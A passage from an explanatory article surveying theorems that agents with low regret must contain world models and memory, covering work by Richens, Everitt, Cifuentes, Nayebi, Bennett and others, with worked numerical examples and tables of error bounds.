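Richens and colleagues also consider agents whose goals must all be met at the next step. Even if such an agent is perfect, the observer can't use its choices to limit the value of any single transition probability P. For each goal, the agent only needs to know which action is most likely to succeed. Its choices would also be optimal in an environment where all actions had identical effects, since every action would then be equally good, and the shared probabilities in that environment could take any values between 0 and 1.

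The agent's choices rank the actions by how likely they are to reach the goal. If the agent turns the pointer when it wants to get from 3 to 0, turning must be at least as likely as pressing to take it there. Longer goals reveal how large the probabilities are because they can offer a choice between different numbers of successes. The 1970 regulator also had a single step and an immediate outcome, which would explain why its map could leave out the effects of its actions.

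### Recovering models in experiments

To test the extraction procedure, Richens and colleagues generated a random environment with 20 states and five actions, in which each action could lead to at most five states. They trained ten agents for each amount of experience, which ranged from 500 to 10,000 steps of random behaviour. Each agent learned its own model of the environment from this experience and planned with that model. The researchers then used a simplified version of the procedure to estimate the transition probabilities from the agents' choices, without access to the agents' models. The table shows some of the mean errors in these estimates.

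| Goal depth | 500 steps of experience | 2,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.111 | 0.066 |
| 50 | 0.157 | 0.077 | 0.034 |
| 200 | 0.155 | 0.073 | 0.031 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.072 | 0.031 |

Increasing the depth from 200 to 600 hardly improved the estimates, probably because the procedure had already recovered the agent's own model, including its mistakes. Richens and colleagues point out that the procedure returns the agent's model if the agent is nearly optimal according to that model, whether or not it is nearly optimal in the real environment.

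Every agent failed completely on some goals, so none of them met the theorem's requirement for any δ below 1. The estimates were still fairly accurate for agents with low average failure rates. All the agents had explicit models from the start, so the experiment shows that one can read a model from an agent's choices, but it does not test whether agents built without a model acquire one.

### Changing the distribution

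*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) keeps the agent's objective the same and varies the probability distribution. The agent makes a single decision that doesn't affect its environment. It knows which change to the distribution has occurred, and must keep its regret below δ after every change in a large class, such as fixing a variable at one value or choosing randomly between several such changes. An observer varies the mixture of changes and notes where the agent's decision switches. In almost all environments where the best decision depends on the distribution, the observer can use a perfect agent's switching points to work out the probabilities and causal relations of all the variables that influence the utility. For small positive δ, the errors grow in proportion to δ, and the observer may miss weak causal links. Richens and Everitt also recovered models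 from simulated decisions in 1,000 random environments with two hidden variables each. They describe their theorem as a more precise, causal version of the good regulator theorem. Handling changes in the distribution requires knowledge that handling different goals alone does not, because an agent can predict how two variables will change together without knowing which causes the other.

Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, extend this result to agents whose actions affect their environment. Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026), in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, drop the assumption that the agent knows which environment it is in. If two environments require different actions in the same state, a nearly optimal agent's memory must distinguish them when it reaches that state. "Nearly optimal" here means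 that the agent's shortfall in value is below

½ρ𝛾^T × gap,

where ρ is a lower limit on how likely nearly optimal agents are to reach the state, T is the latest time at which they do, 𝛾 < 1 is the factor by which each step of delay reduces a reward, and the gap is the value lost by acting wrongly there. If ρ is one in a thousand, the theorem applies only to agents a thousand times closer to optimal than if ρ were 1. Rare states therefore lose much of their protection when the criterion is an average of discounted rewards, even if the agent must meet it in every environment.

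### Agents that randomise or cannot see the state

The 2025 proof assumes that the agent never randomises and always sees the state. Cifuentes (2026) removes both assumptions in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*. An agent that may randomise can toss a coin for its first action. Since the chances of the two alternatives add up to 1, it then succeeds half the time, which is at least half as often as the best agent. An observer learns nothing about P from its choices, so the extended proof needs δ below one half. The observer can then look for the point where the agent's more probable first action changes.

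The resulting bound is looser. With 100 attempts and δ = 0.1, it is 0.079 for P = 0.5, compared with 0.053 for an agent that doesn't randomise. For P = 0.001 it is 0.019, or nineteen times P.

The extension to hidden states is more surprising, because it holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. On the worn dial, an agent that can't see the pointer can turn and press at random, and eventually it will have pressed ten times at position 3. It needs knowledge only for its first action, when it must decide which number of successes is more likely. As Cifuentes observes, these goals test whether the agent knows the odds, not whether it can navigate.

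The extension also assumes that goals refer to the true states, so an agent can achieve a goal without knowing that it has. If goals referred only to what the agent observes and every state looked the same, a perfect agent would need no knowledge of the dynamics. A penalty for slowness might invalidate the result, because wandering at random would no longer be optimal.

Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals are enough. The original test goals list every possible pattern of successes and failures, and the number of patterns grows exponentially with the number of attempts. The new goals offer only two patterns, such as one success or several failures in a row. Suppose a perfect agent prefers three failures in a row to one success, but prefers one success to four failures in a row. Then the probability of success, P, is at most (1 − P)³ and at least (1 − P)⁴, so it lies between 0.276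 and 0.318. For agents that don't randomise, with δ below one half, the method's error shrinks roughly as (log n)/n, faster than the original 1/√n.

### Errors that compound, and single transitions

For any fixed δ below 1, deep enough goals make the 2025 bound as small as one likes. In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that no imperfect agent can keep to one such δ at every depth. Suppose an agent achieves some goal 5% less often than the best agent would. A deeper goal can require the agent to achieve the first one repeatedly, returning to the starting state each time. If the agent repeats its error, its success relative to the best agent is at most 0.95^N after N repetitions, which is below one half from the fourteenth repetition on. For any δ below 1, the agent's relative success therefore falls below 1 − δ at some depth.

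The proof covers agents that don't randomise and whose actions depend only on the goal and the current state. Such agents fail even at much shallower goals. For example, they can never achieve a goal that requires a turn at position 0 and later a press at position 0, because they do the same thing at 0 every time. An agent with memory can achieve this goal, but the proof doesn't cover it, and it might avoid in the long goal the error that it makes in the short one. Errors may well compound in real agents, but this argument doesn't prove that they must.

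The objection doesn't refute the 2025 theorem, which requires the agent to keep to δ only up to a chosen depth. But compounding errors would limit how much greater depth could tighten the error bound. If 1 − δ shrank by 1% with each further attempt, the bound would be tightest at about 100 attempts and then loosen.

Lu and colleagues propose certifying one transition at a time, so that an agent's failures elsewhere don't matter. Their main test goals set exactly r successes in N attempts against exactly r + 1. A perfect agent is indifferent between the two when P = (r + 1)/(N + 1), so its choices place P between two neighbouring points on an evenly spaced grid. For δ below one half, the error on a certified transition is at most

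1/(2(N + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δP(1 − P)/(1 − 2δ).

With 100 attempts and δ = 0.1, this bound is 0.037 for P = 0.5, an improvement on the 2025 bound of 0.053. For P = 0.001, however, it is 0.0063, nearly twice the 2025 bound and six times P. Its second term also stays the same however many attempts the goal allows.

Certification requires the true value of P or a good estimate of it, which Lu and colleagues suggest taking from a simulator or recorded data. The procedure certifies a transition only if this value lies in the range implied by the agent's choices, so the guarantee that the agent's estimate is close largely restates the check. The procedure is therefore useful for auditing an agent in a known test environment, but much less useful for learning about an unknown one. To justify requiring an outside reference, Lu and colleagues prove that when an agent performs badly, one can construct a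 different environment in which the same behaviour would count as competent.

In a maze with 625 states, Lu and colleagues placed a key and a door at certified transitions, and the agent reliably fetched the key and opened the door. When they placed a pen and paper at uncertified transitions, the agent behaved erratically and often got stuck in loops. In a smaller environment with 20 states, errors on certified transitions fell with more attempts, while errors on uncertified ones stayed high. They measured these errors only on transitions with probabilities between 0.05 and 0.95, which leaves out rare ones.

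## Agents that do well on average over many tasks

None of the agents in the experiment by Richens and colleagues met the theorem's requirement, yet the average error of the recovered models fell as goal depth increased, at about the rate the theorem gives. Nayebi proves that an agent with low average regret must have predictive knowledge, even if it randomises, sees only part of its environment and does badly on some tasks. How much it must know depends on how often each task comes up.

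### Bets on future observations

In Nayebi's set-up, a history is everything the agent has observed and done so far. A test consists of a sequence of actions and a set of possible observations. One test for the greenhouse controller is to vent for the next two days and see whether the air is warm on both. The controller bets yes or no, the environment carries out the actions, and the bet succeeds if the controller was right.

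Let p be the probability, given the history, that the answer is yes. The margin, m = |p − 1/2|, measures how far this is from a coin toss. The better bet succeeds with probability 1/2 + m and the wrong one with probability 1/2 − m. An agent that makes the wrong bet with probability w therefore succeeds with probability 1/2 + m − 2mw. Its regret is the shortfall as a share of the best possible success probability:

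δ = 2mw/(1/2 + m) = w × 4m/(1 + 2m).

Suppose the air will be warm on both days with probability 0.75, so the margin is 0.25. A controller that bets "no" 30% of the time succeeds 60% of the time instead of 75%. Its regret is 0.2, which is 0.3 times 2/3.

The factor 4m/(1 + 2m) is 0.18 for a margin of 0.05 and rises to 1 when the answer is certain. Wrong bets on near coin tosses cost little, so low regret gives little information about them. If the margin is at least γ (not the discount factor here), the factor is at least

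c(γ) = 4γ/(1 + 2γ),

and the probability of a wrong bet is at most δ/c(γ).

These tests measure forecasting more than control, because each test fixes the actions and the agent's bet doesn't affect the outcome. Unsurprisingly, an agent needs predictive information to win bets on predictions. The useful part of Nayebi's result is the calculation of how much of this information the agent needs for a given level of average success.

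### What a low average guarantees

Suppose an evaluator draws histories and tests from fixed probability distributions, and the agent's average regret is at most δ̄. Let q be the share of draws with a margin of at least γ. On these draws, the average probability of a wrong bet is at most

δ̄/(q c(γ)).

This holds because these draws contribute at least q c(γ) times their average probability of a wrong bet to the total regret, and the other draws contribute at least zero.

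The next table gives the bound when δ̄ is 0.01 and γ is 0.25, so that c(γ) is 2/3.

| Share of draws with a margin of at least 0.25 | Bound on the average probability of a wrong bet |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.03 |
| 10% | 0.15 |
| 3% | 0.5 |
| 1% | 1.5 |

At 3%, the agent could toss a coin for all these bets. At 1%, the bound is above one and rules nothing out. A better proof would not help, because an agent could get all these bets wrong and still meet the requirement. With no other mistakes, its average regret would be 0.0067 if every margin were 0.25, and exactly 0.01 even if every answer were certain.

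Errors about gales also have little effect if gales are rare. If one in a thousand of the tasks drawn is to predict whether venting in a gale will wreck the greenhouse, a controller that always gets this wrong adds at most 0.001 to its average regret. As an error becomes rarer, its contribution to average regret shrinks in proportion to its probability, while its contribution to entropy shrinks slightly more slowly.

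An evaluator can give tests about venting in gales more weight by choosing a different distribution. If these tests make up a fifth of the draws and have a margin of at least 0.25, the bound on wrong bets about gales falls to 0.075. The best bet on each test doesn't depend on how often the test comes up, so an agent with enough memory can do equally well under both distributions. In the breakdown service example, by contrast, exaggerating the frequency of a quiet road made the service choose a worse map.

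### Transition probabilities on average

When the agent sees the full state, Nayebi applies the same lemma to the goals that Richens and colleagues used. Choosing between "at most k successes" and "more than k" is a bet whose margin is small when k is near the median and large elsewhere. The observer estimates the median, and from it the transition probability, by adding up the agent's probabilities of choosing "more than k" over all values of k.

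The bound is looser than the one for agents that do well on every goal. With 100 attempts, an average regret of 0.01 and transition probabilities of one half, it is about 0.19 at the best choice of γ. The earlier bound was 0.053, even with a regret of 0.1 on each goal.

Nayebi's bound also limits only the average error over all combinations of state, action and next state. This average counts each combination equally, so a state the agent rarely visits matters as much as a common one. But with 20 states and five actions there are 2,000 combinations, and an average error of 0.01 could mean that 20 estimates are completely wrong.

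Nayebi also shows that even exact transition probabilities don't determine everything about the environment. Suppose a hidden coin toss decides whether a lamp lights up. On one machine a button does nothing, and on another it reverses the result of the toss. Both lamps light up half the time, whether or not anyone presses the button, so every bet has the same odds on both machines. But if the lamp lit up without a press, pressing the button would have made no difference on the first machine and would have kept the lamp dark on the second. An agent can therefore do as well as possible at these bets without knowing which machine it has.

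### Policies that ignore the evidence

If nearly every correct answer were yes, an agent could have very low regret by always betting yes. Nayebi calls this a pitfall of the original good regulator theorem, which accepts a constant regulator as a model. Nayebi tries to exclude such trivial tasks by requiring that a positive share of the draws have p at or above 1/2 + γ and a positive share have p at or below 1/2 − γ. Virgo and colleagues accepted trivial models for these tasks.

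With γ at 0.25, if average regret must be at most 0.01, an agent that always bets yes is guaranteed to fail only when more than 1.5% of draws have p at or below 0.25. If 20% do, its average regret is at least 0.13, but if only 1% do, it can be as low as 0.0067, which meets the requirement.

The condition also doesn't exclude agents that ignore their history. Suppose the evaluator pairs each test with its opposite, such as whether the air will be warm and whether it won't, so that half the correct answers are no. If the best bet on each test is the same after every history, an agent can still have zero regret by using a fixed list of answers. It has to know which outcomes are likely, but it doesn't have to remember its history.

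### When an agent has to remember

To show that an agent needs memory, Nayebi considers pairs of histories that end with the same observation but require opposite bets on the same test. For example, a gardener may see either a red or a stormy sky at sunset, but only darkness an hour later. The next day is dry with probability 0.9 after a red sky and 0.2 after a stormy one, so at even odds the gardener should bet on a dry day only after the red sky.

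If the gardener's memory is in the same state after both skies, the gardener must bet on a dry day with the same probability, b, after each. The probability of a wrong bet is 1 − b after a red sky and b after a stormy one, so the average is one half for any b. When both margins are at least γ, the regret averaged over the two histories is therefore at least c(γ)/2.

Now suppose the evaluator draws pairs of histories along with tests, and a is the share of draws in which the memory merges a pair that needs opposite bets with margins of at least γ. The average regret is then at least

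a c(γ)/2.

If average regret is at most 0.01 and γ is 0.25, a can be at most 0.03. When half of all draws require opposite bets, the memory can merge at most 6% of the pairs that require them, weighted by how often they come up. When only 1% of draws do, the memory can merge all of these pairs, and the resulting regret may be as low as 0.0033. Merging adds no regret if no test requires opposite bets. Nayebi therefore says the results are informative only if the evaluation includes enough informative tests.

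*Regret Is Weighted Forgetting* (Bennett, 2026) replaces this lower bound with an exact value for any finite set of cases. A case is a history together with a test, and its weight is its probability multiplied by 4m/(1 + 2m). For each test and each state of the agent's memory, the weights are totaled separately for the cases where yes is the better bet and the cases where no is. The agent can't tell these cases apart, so it does best to choose the bet with the larger total. The smaller totals, summed over all tests and memory states, give the lowest average regret possible with that memory.

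The next table applies this to a gardener who forgets the sky and faces the even-odds bet on a dry day every evening.

| Share of evenings with a stormy sky | Weight of red skies | Weight of stormy skies | Lowest possible regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.444 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| 1% | 0.880 | 0.0075 | 0.0075 |
| 0% | 0.889 | 0 | 0 |

In the second row, the gardener can forget the sky and still have an average regret below 0.01, even though every test is about the weather. If the bet came up on only one evening in ten, and the other tests didn't depend on the sky, these figures would all be a tenth as large.

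Bennett's calculation also separates the regret that is unavoidable with a given memory from the regret due to betting badly with the information available. Bennett trained small neural networks on a simulated task with 16 hidden states and treated their internal activity as memory. Over the first 100 rounds of training, unavoidable regret fell from 0.112 to 0.003, while avoidable regret fell from 0.268 to 0.097. After that, nearly all the regret was avoidable.

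This measure depends on how finely the researcher divides the network's activity into memory states. In a related test on fully trained networks, the forced regret was 0.0097 when Bennett divided each unit's activity into two ranges, and 0.0001 with fifteen. A low figure may therefore partly reflect a fine division, and the network's own bets don't necessarily use all these distinctions.

### Rare kinds of test and hidden conditions

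Nayebi extends the memory theorem to tests that fall into several blocks, such as tests about the weather and tests about the pump. If a block makes up a share s of all tests, merged pairs that need opposite bets can account for at most 2δ̄/(s c(γ)) of the draws within it. With the earlier figures this is 0.03/s, so the bound guarantees nothing for a block that makes up 3% of the tests or less. Under this result, which Nayebi calls "informational modularity", the memory must keep the distinctions needed for each block, but one undivided memory could hold them all.

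The environment may also have hidden conditions that change which bet is better. For example, a pump may sometimes run backwards for a whole season. If enough tests depend on the pump's direction, a controller with low enough regret has to keep track of it. Nayebi compares such persistent variables to functional primitives of emotion, but means this as a claim about how an agent is organised, not about what it feels.

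The memory theorem of Yamin and colleagues requires an agent to be nearly optimal in every environment, regardless of how often each occurs. Suppose nearly optimal agents always reach the state where two environments require different actions, and discounting up to that point is negligible. If the agent's shortfall in value is at most 5% of the loss from acting wrongly there, someone who saw only its memory could tell the two environments apart at least 95% of the time, given equal prior odds. This holds even if the agent meets one of the environments only once in a million runs. If the agent were judged by its average value over environments, it could forget that one and lose almost no value.

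### Recovering exact probabilities

A bet at even odds shows only whether a probability is above or below one half, so the gardener could forget whether the sky was grey or red when the odds were even.

Nayebi shows that adding more fair bets may not help. Suppose a screen will show zeros forever with probability r, and ones forever otherwise. Every test then has a probability of 0, 1 − r, r or 1. The best bets are the same for every r between one half and one, so perfect agents facing r = 0.6 and r = 0.9 would give identical answers to every test.

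As with the gardener, bets with different break-even points can be used to estimate the probability p itself. One such bet is a choice between winning if the event happens and entering a lottery with a known probability λ of winning. The event is the better choice when p is above λ. Nayebi uses K evenly spaced thresholds and estimates p as the agent's average probability of choosing the event across them.

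With ten thresholds, at 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95, a perfect gardener chooses the dry day at six of them after a grey sky and at nine after a red one. The estimates are 0.6 and 0.9, which match the true probabilities of a dry day. For an imperfect agent with average regret δ̄ over all the thresholds, the mean squared error of the estimates is at most

2δ̄ + 1/(4K²).

If δ̄ is 0.01, this allows a typical (root-mean-square) error of about 0.14, however many thresholds there are. If δ̄ is 0.0001 and there are 100 thresholds, the typical error is at most 0.015.

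The agent can still make much larger errors on events that are rarely drawn. If it thinks an event is impossible when the event is certain to happen, it always chooses the lottery, and its regret on that event averages one half. Such events could make up 2% of the draws without raising the average regret above 0.01.

If regret is lower still, an observer can also estimate how the probabilities change after each action and observation. The estimate requires inverting a matrix of estimated probabilities, which can magnify small errors. For example, with five histories, five tests, two actions, two observations and an inverse matrix of norm 2, Nayebi's proof requires an average regret below 0.00025.

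### Compared with the 1970 theorem

Unlike Conant and Ashby's theorem, Nayebi's result doesn't require the agent to be exactly optimal or require choosing the simplest regulator. Its bounds limit how many wrong bets an agent can make and how many histories it can merge, given its average regret. The result can therefore be applied to real agents, at least when someone can measure their regret on a suitable set of tests.

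The 1970 theorem also left out memory, because the regulator saw the current state and needed nothing else. Nayebi's memory theorem is about information the agent must keep after the observation is gone. "Memory" here means any summary of the history that is enough to determine the agent's betting probabilities, so a complete record of the history would qualify. Similarly, Nayebi counts any internal mechanism sufficient to determine or approximate the test probabilities as a predictive world model. The theorems therefore require information, as Wentworth's did, but leave open how the agent represents it.

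The 1970 theorem uses a probability distribution over system states, and Nayebi's result adds one over tests, so missing a distinction can have little effect on the average if either the situation or the test is rare. If gales appear in one history in a hundred, one test in a hundred is about venting, and the two are drawn independently, they coincide in one draw in ten thousand. Getting this combination wrong every time adds at most 0.0001 to a controller's average regret.
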